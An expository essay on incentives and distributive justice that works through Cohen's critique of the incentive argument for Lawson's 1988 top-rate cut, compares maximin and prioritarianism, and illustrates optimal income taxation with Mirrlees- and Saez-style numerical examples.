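# Incentives and Distributive Justice: Maximin, Prioritarianism and the Gains from Advanced AI

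## The question, the principles and a worked example

Distributive justice is the part of political philosophy that deals with how a society should divide income, wealth and other advantages among its members. Several of its leading theories give special weight to the people who have least. These theories all face a practical difficulty, because the amount there is to divide depends on how hard people work and which jobs they take, and those choices depend on what people get to keep. If surgeons, engineers and company founders would produce less under equal pay, an equal society may be poorer, and its poorest members may be worse off than they would be under unequal pay. Some philosophers hold that higher pay for productive people is just in that case, while others hold that it may be worth paying but that a just society would not need to pay it. The disagreement also bears on who should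 share in the income from advanced AI, since the firms and states that build it may build less if they must give away more of the proceeds.

### The 1988 tax cut

On 15 March 1988 Nigel Lawson, the finance minister in Margaret Thatcher's Conservative government in Britain, told the House of Commons that he would abolish every rate of income tax above 40 per cent. The top rate was then 60 per cent, cut from 83 in 1979. UK Parliament's *Income tax*, the official record, shows an uproar that led the deputy speaker to suspend the sitting for ten minutes. Lawson argued that high rates destroy enterprise, encourage avoidance and drive talented people abroad, so that over time they raise less revenue than lower rates would. He expected the income tax changes to cost £4¼ billion in the first year beyond the usual adjustment for inflation, about a quarter of it for measures other than higher thresholds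 and a lower basic rate. As evidence for the longer run, he pointed out that since the 1979 cut the tax paid by the top 5 per cent of taxpayers had risen by a third in real terms, while everyone else paid about the same. That comparison is weak evidence, because top earners' pay before tax could have risen for reasons unconnected with tax rates.

Three days later John Major, then a Treasury minister, put the case to a party meeting in broader terms. In *Mr Major's Speech on Taxation*, Major (1988) argued that high tax rates remove the incentive to invest and take risks, and that without such incentives there are fewer jobs and lower living standards "For everyone". Those two words matter more to the philosophical question than Lawson's revenue figures. Someone who cares chiefly about the poor has no special reason to welcome a tax cut because it enriches the rich, or even because it raises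 national income, but seems bound to support one that makes the poor better off.

The Oxford philosopher G. A. Cohen, a socialist, took Lawson's cut as his example when he examined this reasoning in lectures at Stanford. Cohen (1991), in *Incentives, Inequality, and Community*, first set aside some older defences of inequality: that high earners have a right to what they produce, that they deserve it, or that inequality raises the sum of happiness. The incentive argument needs none of these. Slightly shortened, it runs:

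1. Economic inequalities are just when they make the worst-off people materially better off. (This is the normative premise.)
2. When the top tax rate is 40 per cent, talented rich people produce more than they do when it is 60 per cent, and the worst off are materially better off as a result. (This is the factual premise.)
3. Therefore the top rate should not go back up to 60 per cent.

Cohen mentions two ways the cut might benefit the worst off. The rich might work so much harder that the government collects more tax at the lower rate and has more to redistribute, or their extra output might include better jobs for badly off people. A defender of the cut needs only one of these. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Justice and the social ethos*, a set of notes for a 2012 course, restates the argument with a top rate of 35 per cent and adds that a higher rate might well narrow the gap between rich and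 poor. The argument can succeed even if the gap grows, because it concerns how much the poor have.

Cohen's objection is narrower than the word "incentive" suggests. He had in mind high rewards for skill and left aside returns on invested capital. He did not object to extra pay for especially unpleasant work, which may only make up for a burden, or to measures that help people out of a poverty trap, where those who earn more lose most of the gain in withdrawn benefits. He also did not contest the factual premise, but objected to the part that talented people themselves play in making it true.

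### Equality, maximin, the difference principle and prioritarianism

Different principles can support the normative premise. The simplest is a belief in equality itself, which Derek Parfit formulated in *Equality or Priority?* (1995) as the view that it is in itself bad if some people are worse off than others. Parfit thought this view open to a serious objection, which he called levelling down. If a natural disaster took away everything extra the better off had and helped nobody, inequality would disappear, so on this view the disaster would be in one way a change for the better. Some egalitarians accept that consequence and reply that equality is not all that matters. They can still endorse the incentive argument, but with regret, since they must count every inequality as bad even when the gain to the poor outweighs it.

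Maximin ranks distributions only by how well off the worst-off person or group is. The name comes from the theory of choice under uncertainty, where the maximin rule compares options by their worst possible results. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1971) illustrates the rule with three options, each with three possible payoffs in hundreds of dollars: −7, 8 and 12; −8, 7 and 14; and 5, 6 and 8. Maximin selects the last option, whose worst result is a gain of 500 dollars, over options that could lose 700 or 800. Rawls thought the rule was a poor guide to most choices. He argued that it becomes reasonable when the chooser cannot estimate probabilities, cares little for gains above a secure minimum, and faces intolerable risks under the alternatives. He thought people would be in this position if they had to choose the principles of their society behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing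 their own class, talents or aims in life.

According to Rawls, they would choose principles that include the difference principle: social and economic inequalities are just only if they work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. Equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity take priority over it. The difference principle is more specific than maximin because it applies to what Rawls called the basic structure, a society's main political, legal and economic institutions, and compares the life prospects of typical positions, such as that of an unskilled worker, rather than those of named individuals. Rawls was unclear about inequalities that neither help nor harm the worst off, such as 10 and 15 instead of 10 and 10. Parfit found three incompatible answers in a single section of the book: that the equal outcome is better, that the two are equally good, and that the unequal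 outcome is better. Maximin, as defined here, ranks the two outcomes equally.

Prioritarianism is the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Parfit, who named it the Priority View, compared it to breathing at altitude. People high on a mountain find it harder to breathe, but their trouble has nothing to do with the people lower down, and they would have it if the valley were empty. In the same way the prioritarian attends to how badly off someone is in absolute terms. Inequality as such is of no concern, so levelling down has nothing to be said for it. The usual formula is

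W = g(u₁) + g(u₂) + … + g(uₙ)

where u₁ is the well-being of the first person, u₂ that of the second and so on, and W is the value of the whole distribution. The function g is increasing, so that more well-being always counts for something, and strictly concave, so that each further unit counts for less than the one before. Take the square root as g. Lifting someone from 4 to 9 then adds 1 to the total, and so does lifting someone from 9 to 16: five units for the poorer person weigh as much as seven for the richer. This is a different point from the familiar one that an extra pound does more for a poor person than for a rich one. The units here already measure how much good the pound does, and the prioritarian then gives that good itself a diminishing weight.

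If g were a straight line, the formula would give utilitarianism, which adds up well-being. Parfit admitted that how sharply g should bend is a matter of judgement. The sharper the bend, the closer the view comes to giving the worst off absolute priority. Parfit read the difference principle as an extreme version of the Priority View that applies only to institutions.

Rawls accepted that incentives can justify inequality. People who start life in the entrepreneurial class have better prospects than those who start among unskilled labourers, and he asked what could justify the difference. He answered that better prospects "act as incentives" and may encourage entrepreneurs to make the economy more efficient and speed up innovation, with gains that eventually reach the labourers. He declined to consider how far this is true, and claimed only that something of the kind must be true if the inequality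 is to be just. So a follower of Rawls can accept the first premise of the argument for Lawson's tax cut and still reject the second. Cohen observed that left-wing liberals usually do this for inequalities as large as those in Britain and America.

### Two people and three outcomes

A small example shows where the principles agree and what their agreement depends on. There are two people, one of whom is talented, meaning able to produce much more that others want. The numbers measure overall well-being, including the burden of work, rather than money. In outcome A, they have equal shares and the talented person works at an ordinary pace. In B, the talented person receives extra reward and works harder, and part of the extra output goes to the untalented person. In C, the talented person works as hard as in B without the extra reward, and they share equally.

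| Outcome | Talented | Untalented | Lowest | Total | Sum of square roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 6.32 |
| B | 20 | 12 | 12 | 32 | 7.94 |
| C | 16 | 16 | 16 | 32 | 8.00 |

Maximin ranks C first, then B, then A, as does prioritarianism with square roots. A utilitarian is indifferent between B and C, and someone who cared only about equality would be indifferent between A and C.

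The prioritarian prefers C only narrowly. If C gave each person 15, maximin would still rank it first, as it would for any equal share above 12, but the sum of square roots would fall to 7.75, below the figure for B. The break-even point is an equal share of about 15.75. A more sharply curved g would lower that point towards 12, but any prioritarian will accept a somewhat lower minimum for a large enough gain to those who are better off.

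A society can reach C only if the talented person works as hard as in B for no extra reward. Taxes can equalise incomes, but they cannot make anyone work that hard. A government could order talented people into the jobs where they produce most, but they would then lose their freedom to choose an occupation. *Solving which trilemma?* describes the claim that no society can have all three of equality, freedom of occupational choice and Pareto. Pareto is the requirement never to pass up a change that benefits some people and harms none. Staying at A passes up such a change. Rawls gave up equality and accepted incentives, which leads to B. Cohen thought that a society could keep all three and reach C if a shared egalitarian outlook moved talented people to work hard voluntarily.

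The talented person has 16 in C and only 10 in A, so if there were only two people, self-interest might lead her to C, unless she held out for B. The example makes better sense if each person stands for a large group. If one engineer among a million works harder under equal shares, she bears all of the extra effort and gets a negligible part of the extra output. Each engineer therefore eases off, and they all end up in A although every one of them would prefer C.

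If C is unavailable, both principles choose B over A, maximin because 12 is a higher minimum than 10, and prioritarianism because 7.94 is more than 6.32. Fisher and McClennen (2011), in *The Pareto Argument for Inequality Revisited*, reconstruct a similar argument in Rawls. On this argument, the division should start out equal, as in A, because nobody deserves their native talents. But if some unequal arrangement would make everyone better off, it is irrational to refuse it, and the parties should move to the most equal arrangement in which nobody can gain without someone else losing. If only A and B are available, that arrangement is B. If C is also available, the same reasoning leads to C, which is better than A for both people and more equal than B. The argument for inequality therefore works only when C is unavailable, and in this example the choices of talented people make it unavailable.

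### What "limit" could mean

A society's feasible set is the set of outcomes it can reach, given its resources, its technology and whatever behaviour one takes as fixed. An incentive constraint is a limit on that set that comes from how people will choose to act. The statement that incentive constraints limit what justice can demand can mean three different things.

One view is that incentives change the principle itself. In the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls lets the people behind the veil of ignorance know the laws of economics and psychology, because he thinks a conception of justice has to suit the kind of social cooperation it will regulate. It counts against a principle if people would never come to want to live by it, even under institutions that satisfied it. On this view, facts about motivation help determine what justice is, and an outcome such as B need not fall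 short of any higher standard.

Another claim is that incentives change what the principle recommends, but not the principle itself. If the aim is to make the worst off as well off as possible, C is the right choice when all three outcomes are available, and B is right when only A and B are. A finance ministry reasons this way when it takes people's responses to taxation as given and looks for the rate that most benefits the poor. B is then the right policy, but a society in which B is the best available policy may not be just.

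The remaining possibility is that incentives change only what a society can achieve. Justice would then require C even if nobody were willing to work for it, and B would be the best available departure from justice. Cohen's lecture *Justice Incentives and Selfishness* relies on a related contrast between normative defences of inequality, which present it as just, and factual defences, which present it as unavoidable. Rawls offered a normative defence, but Cohen thought it was at most a factual one. Cohen noticed that Rawls had written in a 1957 article that people might regard incentive inequalities as "concessions to human nature". The nearly identical paragraph in the 1971 book drops that phrase and says that people may regard these inequalities as necessary to cover the costs of training and to encourage effective performance. The edit alone does not show that Rawls had changed his mind,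 but a concession to human nature does sound like something short of full justice.

Rawls and many of his defenders hold that B can be fully just. An economist who designs taxes needs only the weaker claim that B is the best policy, given how people behave. Cohen accepts that B may be a sensible choice for a government, but thinks it remains unjust as long as talented people could bring about C and choose not to. All of them could support Lawson's 40 per cent rate if the factual premise were true, but still disagree about whether high earners who would produce less at 60 per cent were acting justly.

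## How economists put incentives into maximin and prioritarian policy

Economists who study taxation usually keep the principle of justice fixed and treat incentives only as a limit on which outcomes a government can reach. Diamond and Saez (2011) describe their field this way in *The Case for a Progressive Tax*, listing people's responses to taxation as a constraint alongside limited resources. The earlier example assumed the figures for outcome B. Economists try to calculate such figures by working out how much able people have to keep and how much a government can then pass on to everyone else.

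### The Mirrlees problem

James Mirrlees's *An Exploration in the Theory of Optimum Income Taxation* (1971) set up the problem in the form economists still use. People in the model have the same tastes but differ in ability, so some produce more per hour than others. Each person chooses how much to work by weighing consumption against leisure. The government wants to redistribute from the more able to the less able, but it observes income rather than ability, and income also depends on how much someone works. An income tax therefore has to treat a person of low ability who works hard the same as a person of high ability who works little, if both earn the same income.

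Whatever a government offers to low earners, it also offers to able people who choose to earn little. Able people must therefore do at least as well by earning a high income as by earning what the less able earn, a condition called the incentive constraint. Mirrlees pointed out that a government could not keep redistributing to the point where an extra pound had the same social value in everyone's hands, because such a tax system "would completely discourage unpleasant work".

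Mirrlees left out saving and assumed that nobody can emigrate, although he thought the threat of migration had a large influence on real tax systems. His model therefore does not cover Lawson's worry that high tax rates drive talented people abroad.

### A two-person tax model

With only two people, one can solve the problem by hand. Suppose that well-being equals consumption minus half the square of income divided by ability:

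u = c − ½(z/n)²

Here c is consumption, z is income before tax and n is ability. Earning income z takes effort z/n, and the burden of effort grows faster than effort. One person has ability 2 and the other has ability 1, so the more able person can earn any given income with half the effort.

Without taxes, both consume what they earn. Each keeps earning until the burden of an extra unit of income, z/n², reaches one unit, so the able person earns 4 and the less able person earns 1. The total burden of effort is 2 for her and 0.5 for him. After subtracting it from consumption, her well-being is 2 and his is 0.5.

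Now suppose the government can see ability and charges the able person a fixed sum, whatever she earns. She still keeps every extra unit of income, so she still earns 4. Each unit the government transfers lowers her well-being by one and raises his by one, so total well-being stays at 2.5. When the total is fixed, maximin favours an equal split. So does every strictly concave prioritarian function, because a unit counts for more when it goes to the worse-off person. The government therefore transfers 0.75, which leaves each person with 1.25.

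If the government sees only incomes, it might try the same transfer by taking 0.75 from anyone who earns 4 and giving 0.75 to anyone who earns 1. The able person is then left with 1.25 if she earns 4. If she earns 1, she consumes 1.75 and bears a burden of 0.125, which leaves her with 1.625. She therefore earns 1, so nobody pays the tax and the government has no money for the transfer.

To avoid this, the government has to leave her at least as well off as she would be with his income and his consumption. An income of z costs him ½z² in effort and would cost her only ⅛z², so the constraint is:

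her well-being ≥ his well-being + ⅜z²

where z is what he earns. If he earns 1, the gap between them must be at least 0.375. The government can then reach about 1.44 for her and 1.06 for him without any loss of output. To narrow the gap further, it has to make his position less attractive to her, and it does so by taxing his last units of income and giving him a larger grant. He then earns less than 1. Some worthwhile work goes undone, but the government can take more from her before she would rather copy him. If she goes on earning 4 and the constraint holds exactly, their levels of well-being are:

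his = 1 + z/2 − 7z²/16

hers = 1 + z/2 − z²/16

Maximin selects the z that maximises the first expression, which is z = 4/7, or about 0.57. A prioritarian who uses logarithms maximises the sum of the logarithms of the two expressions, which gives a z of about 0.91. The able person earns 4 throughout the table, and all figures in it are rounded.

| Policy | Less able person earns | Transfer | Able | Less able | Total |
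|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Tax on ability, either principle | 1 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| Income tax, prioritarian (logarithms) | 0.91 | 0.60 | 1.40 | 1.09 | 2.50 |
| Income tax, maximin | 0.57 | 0.73 | 1.27 | 1.14 | 2.41 |

In this model, maximin and prioritarianism agree when the government can tax ability but disagree when it can tax only income. The incentive constraint causes the disagreement because it means that greater equality reduces total well-being. Moving from the prioritarian income tax to the maximin one raises the less able person's well-being by 0.05 and lowers the able person's by 0.14. Maximin favours this change however large the able person's loss. Logarithmic prioritarianism does not, because it gives a unit of well-being only about 1.3 times as much weight for the less able person as for the able person.

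Expected well-being is also lower under the maximin income tax. Someone with an even chance of being either person could expect 1.20, compared with 1.25 under the tax on ability. Tuomala and Weinzierl (2020), in *Prioritarianism and Optimal Taxation*, cite the economist Louis Kaplow for the general objection that, behind a veil of ignorance, a prioritarian policy can give everyone lower expected well-being than a utilitarian one. Unlike Rawls, many economists assume that people behind the veil have an equal chance of being anyone, which is one reason they usually start from utilitarianism.

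The agreement in the second row of the table depends on the assumption that an extra unit of consumption adds the same well-being however much someone already consumes. In Mirrlees's model, each extra unit adds less. There, a government that could tax ability and wanted to maximize total well-being would give everyone the same consumption and have the able work more, leaving them worse off than the less able. Mirrlees found that the able would still end up worse off under a more egalitarian, prioritarian objective. Maximin would rule that out, so in his model the principles differ even without the constraint. Under an income tax, the able can never do worse than the less able, because they can always choose to earn the same income.

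A tax on ability also raises the problem of occupational freedom. Mirrlees called such a tax equivalent to "direction of labour". In the two-person model, an able person who preferred to earn 1 would still owe 0.75, and her well-being would fall to 0.125. The tax leaves her little choice but to take the better-paid job, even though nobody orders her to.

### The top tax rate

In both income-tax solutions, the able person keeps all of her last unit of earnings. Economists have proved this result more generally. A tax on the highest earner's last pound only discourages work, because there is nobody further up to collect from. Diamond and Saez consider the result irrelevant to policy because it applies only to the single highest earner, who is half the population in the two-person model but one person among millions in a real country.

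Saez (2001), in *Using Elasticities to Derive Optimal Income Tax Rates*, derived a formula that suits top earners as a group. In its simplest version, the best tax rate on income above some high threshold is:

t = (1 − g)/(1 − g + a e)

The rate t covers all taxes on extra earnings, including taxes on spending. The number g is the social value of an extra pound for top earners, relative to a pound of government revenue. It is not the function g in the prioritarian formula. The number a measures how thin the top tail of the income distribution is. It equals the average income of people above the threshold, divided by the amount by which that average exceeds the threshold. The richest 1 per cent of American taxpayers had incomes above roughly $400,000 in 2007 and averaged about $1.2 million, so a was 1.2/0.8, or 1.5. The elasticity e is the percentage change in reported income when the share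 people keep after tax rises by one per cent.

The formula gives the best top rate, at which the gain from a further small increase equals the loss. If nobody changed their behaviour, a small increase would collect more tax from all the income above the threshold. Each pound collected is a pound lost to top earners, which counts for g, so the net gain is 1 − g per pound. But top earners would also keep a smaller share of what they earn, so they would report less income, and the government would lose tax at the rate t on the reduction. The larger e is, the larger this reduction. A thick tail, meaning a low value of a, makes the best rate higher because more of top earners' income lies above the threshold.

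Under maximin, g is zero because top earners are not the worst off, and the formula then gives the rate that collects the most revenue. With a = 1.5, that rate is 73 per cent if e is 0.25 and 57 per cent if e is 0.5. A prioritarian gives top earners some weight, but with g = 0.25 and e = 0.25 the best rate only falls to 67 per cent. Even that value of g is generous to the rich. Diamond and Saez calculate that if the social value of a dollar falls in proportion to income, a dollar for an average member of the top 1 per cent is worth about 4 per cent as much as a dollar for the median family. At the top of the distribution, a moderate disagreement about e therefore changes the best rate more than the choice between maximin and prioritarianism does.

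As e falls towards zero, t rises towards 100 per cent for any g below 1. Incentives then no longer limit the tax on top incomes, and the two principles imply the same top rate.

One can also use the formula to find the value of e at which a given tax rate is best for the poor. With a = 1.5 and g = 0, Lawson's 40 per cent is best only if e is 1, and the old 60 per cent is best if e is about 0.44. This check is rough, because Britain's top tail may have been thinner than America's and Lawson's rate left out taxes on spending. If a was 2, an e of 0.75 would justify 40 per cent. Diamond and Saez make the same calculation for the American top rate of 2011, about 42.5 per cent with all taxes included, which would be right if e were 0.9. With e at 0.25, it would be right only if a dollar for a top earner were worth 72 per cent as much as a dollar of public revenue.

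They also warn that e, and therefore the incentive constraint, depends partly on how well a government writes its tax laws. Part of e reflects tax avoidance, such as relabelling income or moving it from one year to another, which a government can reduce by closing loopholes. Using two estimates from the same study, they calculate a best top rate of 54 per cent with the deductions that American law allowed and 80 per cent with none.

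Neither maximin nor prioritarianism could support a top tax rate above the one that collects the most revenue. Cutting such a rate would benefit top earners and bring in more money for everyone else. People who object to inequality itself might still want a higher rate. Stern's *On the Specification of Models of Optimum Income Taxation* quotes the historian R. H. Tawney, who thought egalitarians should admit to wanting the rich poorer as well as the poor richer.

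### What the simulations recommend

To find a whole tax schedule, economists choose a principle, a distribution of abilities and assumptions about how people respond to taxes, then compute the best schedule. Mirrlees did this first, and was surprised that the results did not support high tax rates. When he added up well-being without giving extra priority to the worse off, and the government needed 7 per cent of output for its own spending, marginal rates (the tax on an extra pound of income) fell from 26 per cent on low incomes to 16 per cent on high ones. In these calculations, the poor did much worse because the government could tax only income, not ability. If it could tax ability, everyone would consume 0.19 units. Under the best income tax, people with no ability to earn would consume 0.03, and someone at the 99th percentile of ability would consume 0.38.

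A more egalitarian principle raises the rates. Stern reports that the median person's marginal tax rate was 22 per cent in that first case and 33 per cent when Mirrlees gave priority to the worse off. Some of the increase arose because the second case also assumed that the government needed more revenue, 12 per cent of output instead of 7. But when Mirrlees kept the prioritarian objective and assumed a revenue need of only 2 per cent, rates near the middle were still around 30 per cent. In the early 1970s the British economist Anthony Atkinson applied maximin in the same model and found a rate of about 50 per cent for the median person.

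Stern thought that Atkinson had turned to maximin partly because Mirrlees's optimal tax rates were so low, and argued that higher rates did not require a more egalitarian principle. Mirrlees had assumed that people swap work for leisure quite readily when their pay falls. Statistical studies of working hours suggested a much weaker response, which raises the optimal rates. Stern proved that if people will not substitute leisure for goods at all, the optimal marginal rate is 100 per cent.

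Saez later ran simulations with American earnings data from 1992, which allow a direct comparison of the two influences. One of his objectives is maximin. He calls the other utilitarian, but the version below subtracts the burden of work from each person's consumption and adds up the logarithms of the results, as the prioritarian did in the two-person model. This objective is utilitarian if well-being is the logarithm, and prioritarian if well-being is the quantity inside it. The guaranteed income is what someone with no earnings receives, as a percentage of average income.

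| Elasticity | Objective | Average marginal rate | Rate on the highest incomes | Guaranteed income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Sum of logarithms | 51% | 68% | 33% |
| 0.25 | Maximin | 68% | 68% | 55% |
| 0.5 | Sum of logarithms | 38% | 51% | 21% |
| 0.5 | Maximin | 52% | 51% | 42% |

When the elasticity is 0.25, the poorest people's guaranteed income is 55 per cent of the average under maximin and 33 per cent under the sum of logarithms. The tax rate on the highest incomes is the same under both objectives, because both give an extra dollar for the very rich a weight that falls to zero. The principles differ over how heavily to tax people in the lower and middle parts of the distribution, as in the two-person model, where the less able person's marginal rate was 43 per cent under maximin and 9 per cent under prioritarianism. Beliefs about behaviour matter about as much as the principle.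 A supporter of maximin who thinks the elasticity is 0.5 would choose an average marginal rate of 52 per cent, almost the same as a prioritarian who thinks it is 0.25.

These figures assume that people do not work more simply because a tax has made them poorer. Sattinger (2019) points out that the analytic results in this literature have generally relied on such assumptions. When Saez let people make up for lost income by working more, the average rates at an elasticity of 0.25 rose to 59 per cent for the sum of logarithms and 77 per cent for maximin.

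Tuomala and Weinzierl examined how the strength of priority for the worse off changes tax policy in a chapter of *Prioritarianism in Practice*. They used a formula from Mirrlees in which a number, β, sets that strength. A β of zero gives utilitarianism, and the formula approaches maximin as β grows without limit. Marginal tax rates tended to rise for everyone as β rose. Raising β from 0 to 1 had a marked effect, but going from 1 to maximin added little to marginal rates and hardly anything to the amount of redistribution.

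That would be convenient, because a government could then settle on some priority without deciding exactly how much. But β has meaning only relative to the scale used to measure well-being. If all the well-being numbers are doubled, a β of 0.5 has the same effect that a β of 1 had before. In Mirrlees's model, a β of 1 gave the median person a rate of 33 per cent, well below Atkinson's 50 per cent for maximin. Tuomala and Weinzierl themselves stress how sensitive such results are. Under maximin in their main case, marginal rates fall steadily as income rises, but under a different assumption about how people value consumption, the rates rise over almost the whole income range.

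A policy meant to help the poor can have marginal rates that fall as income rises, because a high marginal rate on low incomes discourages only the people who earn about that much, while everyone who earns more also pays the tax on that slice of income. Maximin gives no weight to the burden on any of them unless they are the worst off, so it favours collecting as much as possible this way to finance the largest possible grant. Average tax rates (the share of total income paid in tax) still rise with income, and Tuomala and Weinzierl found that they rise most steeply under maximin.

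The best policy under maximin depends on who counts as worst off. In Saez's maximin simulations the worst off are people who cannot earn anything, so the best policy is the one with the largest guaranteed income. A policy that aims to help Rawls's unskilled workers may look different. Diamond and Saez recommend subsidies for low earnings, on the grounds that low earners respond to taxes and benefits mainly by deciding whether to work at all. If a government pays a little more to people in low-paid jobs, some people who were out of work take jobs, and the government saves part of their benefits. But the case for the subsidy also requires giving some weight to gains for low-paid workers, as prioritarians do. Maximin gives those gains no weight if people without work are worse off still. The "Rawlsian" tax schedules in this literature are therefore maximin schedules, and they do not settle what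 the difference principle requires.

Actual tax systems do not closely resemble the prioritarian schedules. Tuomala and Weinzierl drew on earlier studies that had inferred from existing taxes the weights that would justify them. For the United States, almost every version of their calculation implied more weight for people with higher well-being, the reverse of prioritarianism. They concluded that there is no strong evidence that prioritarianism guides existing tax policy. Tax rates are an uncertain guide to a government's values, though, because a government that cares about the poor may still choose low rates if it believes e is high or if rich people have political influence.

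### Taking behaviour as given

The elasticity e summarises many kinds of conduct. After a tax rise, a surgeon may work fewer hours because she is exhausted and can no longer afford the help that kept her going, or because she would rather play golf at the new rate of pay. An executive may do the same work but take the pay in another form. Diamond and Saez separate avoidance from changes in real work because a government can reduce avoidance. They have no similar reason to separate the surgeon's two motives, since the same fall in reported income has the same effect on revenue and on the best tax rate under either motive.

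A moral judgement about high earners can't easily enter through the weights either. Stantcheva and Saez have shown that economists can derive the weights in these formulas from various principles of justice, not only from a sum of well-being. Someone who disapproved of the golfer could then give less weight to the golfer's income. That would lower g, but maximin already sets g at zero for top earners, so the revenue-maximising rate would not change unless e did.

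Mirrlees thought that many highly skilled people find their work attractive up to a point, and he conceded that at high incomes people sometimes seem to work for reasons that have little to do with pay. But he judged it improbable that "social convention, psychological need, or the imperatives of cooperative behaviour" mainly determine how much people work in the long run. This prediction may well be correct, but it does not show that people are justified in acting as he predicts. In the two-person model, the government could give both people 1.25 through an ordinary income tax if the able person went on earning 4. She would earn 1 instead, because that would give her 1.625, and the less able person ends up with at most 1.14. The calculation takes her choice as given, so the result is the same whether or not she has a good reason for it.

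## Cohen's objection to paying the talented more

Cohen's objection rests on the fact that high earners decide for themselves how hard to work, while a finance ministry can only take their behaviour as given. An economist and a surgeon can both argue for low taxes on the grounds that high earners will work less if taxes rise. Unlike the economist, the surgeon helps to make that premise true, so she has to explain why she would work less.

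### The interpersonal test

Most arguments for a policy include a prediction about how people will respond to it. In Cohen's terms, such an argument is a comprehensive justification only if those people are justified in behaving as predicted. Many sensible policies have no comprehensive justification. Prison sentences, for example, may be worth having because they deter burglars, but people who would commit burglary if it went unpunished would not be justified in doing so. Cohen thinks this result is harmless, because the need for such a policy already shows that something is wrong with the society.

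He proposes an interpersonal test to find these gaps. An argument passes if it still justifies the policy when any member of society gives it to any other. A change of speaker can weaken an argument for various reasons. If one person wants a fishing rod for fun and another needs it to catch dinner, the hungry one might kindly give it up because the other takes disappointment badly, but it would be much less attractive for the other to claim the rod for that reason. Cohen concentrates on speakers who make one of the argument's premises true and cannot justify doing so.

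Cohen's extreme example is a kidnapper who argues that children should be with their parents, that he will return the child only if the parents pay, and that the parents should therefore pay. A friend of the family could make the same argument in good faith, and the parents may well be right to act on it. The argument is just as sound when the kidnapper makes it, but the parents can ask him why he won't simply return the child, and he has no acceptable answer.

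Cohen then imagines managers and professionals addressing low-paid workers, unemployed people and others who depend on the state. The speakers argue that public policy should make the worst off better off. If the top tax rate goes back to 60 per cent, they will work less and their listeners will be poorer, so the rate should stay at 40. A listener asks why they would work less, when they could work as hard under the higher tax and still be much better off than anyone in the audience. The speakers cannot reply that their high pay is necessary to help the poor, because only their own intentions make it necessary. They might reply that the listener would do the same in their place. Cohen compares this with a slave owner telling a slave that the slave would also have kept slaves if he had been born a slave owner, which could be true without justifying slavery.

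The argument gives poor people a reason to vote for the lower rate, since they cannot change what the rich intend. But Cohen thinks they could also rationally vote against it, just as strikers sometimes hold out longer than makes financial sense because they do not want to go along with something they think unfair.

People who accept that they owe each other reasons of this kind form what Cohen calls a justificatory community. He does not expect them all to feel affection for one another. But if high earners cannot justify the conduct that a policy has to accommodate, or do not think they need to, everyone else has to predict and work around their behaviour as if they were outsiders. Cohen concludes that the incentive argument can justify inequality only in a society where rich and poor do not form such a community. He leaves open who ought to belong to the same community, including whether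 rich and poor countries should.

Cohen concedes that holding a child differs in major ways from withholding labour, and he does not think high earners are as bad as kidnappers. Most obviously, the kidnapper has no right to hold the child, while most people think workers have a right to decide how hard they work. That right protects a high earner from being forced to work harder, but it does not show that she has a good reason to work less. If she also claims a right to whatever the market will pay her, she is appealing to an entitlement, and the incentive argument is supposed to work without one.

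High earners may not be threatening anyone either. Many philosophers distinguish threats from warnings, and on that distinction a person who would really prefer to work less at a 60 per cent tax rate is only warning others of what she will do. Cohen grants this, but points out that a kidnapper who likes children, and would rather keep the child than return it without a ransom, is also only giving a warning.

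The difference that gives Cohen the most trouble is that no single high earner makes the factual premise true, since it depends on many of them making similar choices. He replies that a member of a large gang of kidnappers could not defend his part by pointing out that the others would manage without him. The reply is less convincing about blame, since gang members plan a crime together, while most high earners just accept the going rate. But Cohen's main aim was to test an argument, and for that it is enough that high earners as a group could make the premise false.

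### Unwilling or unable

If high earners could not work as hard at a 60 per cent tax rate as they do at 40 per cent, they would not have to justify working less at the higher rate. Cohen considers two ways this might be true. One is that an executive under great strain may need more expensive rest than an average wage would buy. Cohen accepts that such needs could exist, but thinks they would account for only a fraction of the income gap that remains after a 60 per cent tax, so high earners could already afford to meet them.

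The other possibility is that people need the prospect of high pay to keep working, whatever they later spend it on. Cohen thinks this is true mainly of people who are used to high rewards or believe they have a right to them, and that neither fact can justify inequality at a basic level. Upbringing and education can change what people expect. And if talented people cannot work without high pay only because they think it is right, it is circular to argue that it is right because they cannot work without it.

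At the seminar after the lectures, the philosopher Samuel Scheffler objected that people cannot summon some motives at will. A runner may need a rival to reach her fastest time, however sincerely she wants to run fast alone. High pay might work in the same way, and Cohen had not shown otherwise. Cohen accepted the criticism. He answered that the runner is motivated by the wish to do well or to beat others, which can produce enormous effort without money. He also thought it misleading to imagine one heroic surgeon on a modest salary among rich colleagues, because in an egalitarian society her colleagues would earn modest salaries too. But he admitted that he was setting the problem aside unsolved, and that equality could not be a policy goal without modification if large egalitarian societies proved psychologically impossible. His claim that high earners are unwilling, rather than unable,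 to work as hard for less pay therefore depends partly on an unproven assumption about psychology.

Dietsch (2022) questions Rawls and Cohen's shared assumption that a society's output depends heavily on a select group of talented individuals. What makes someone especially productive in a job is partly how their society organises production. This affects both Rawls's argument and Cohen's. If surgeons can hold out for high pay because there are few training places, a government could train more surgeons, and the poor would depend less on the restraint of those already qualified.

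### The inequalities Cohen accepts

Cohen compares three combinations of work and tax. The poor do best if talented people work hard at a 60 per cent tax, next best if they work hard at 40 per cent, and worst if they work less at 60 per cent. Talented people most prefer working hard at 40 per cent, then working less at 60 per cent, then working hard at 60 per cent. Cohen is concerned with how well off the talented would be if they worked hard at 60 per cent anyway.

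Some overworked surgeons would lead miserable lives if they worked the same hours for less money. Cohen treats their extra pay as compensation for unpleasant work, since it leaves them no better off overall than other people. He thinks such cases are uncommon. Most high earners who kept working hard at the higher tax rate would still have larger incomes and more fulfilling jobs than ordinary people. Followers of Rawls can't easily disagree, because Rawls held that people enjoy using their abilities more as those abilities become more developed and complex. If he was right, skilled work often benefits the person who does it.

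Cohen also accepts pay that covers what someone strictly needs to do a job. He sets aside talented people who are bluffing when they say they would work less at 60 per cent. In their case the factual premise is false, so the incentive argument fails even without his objection.

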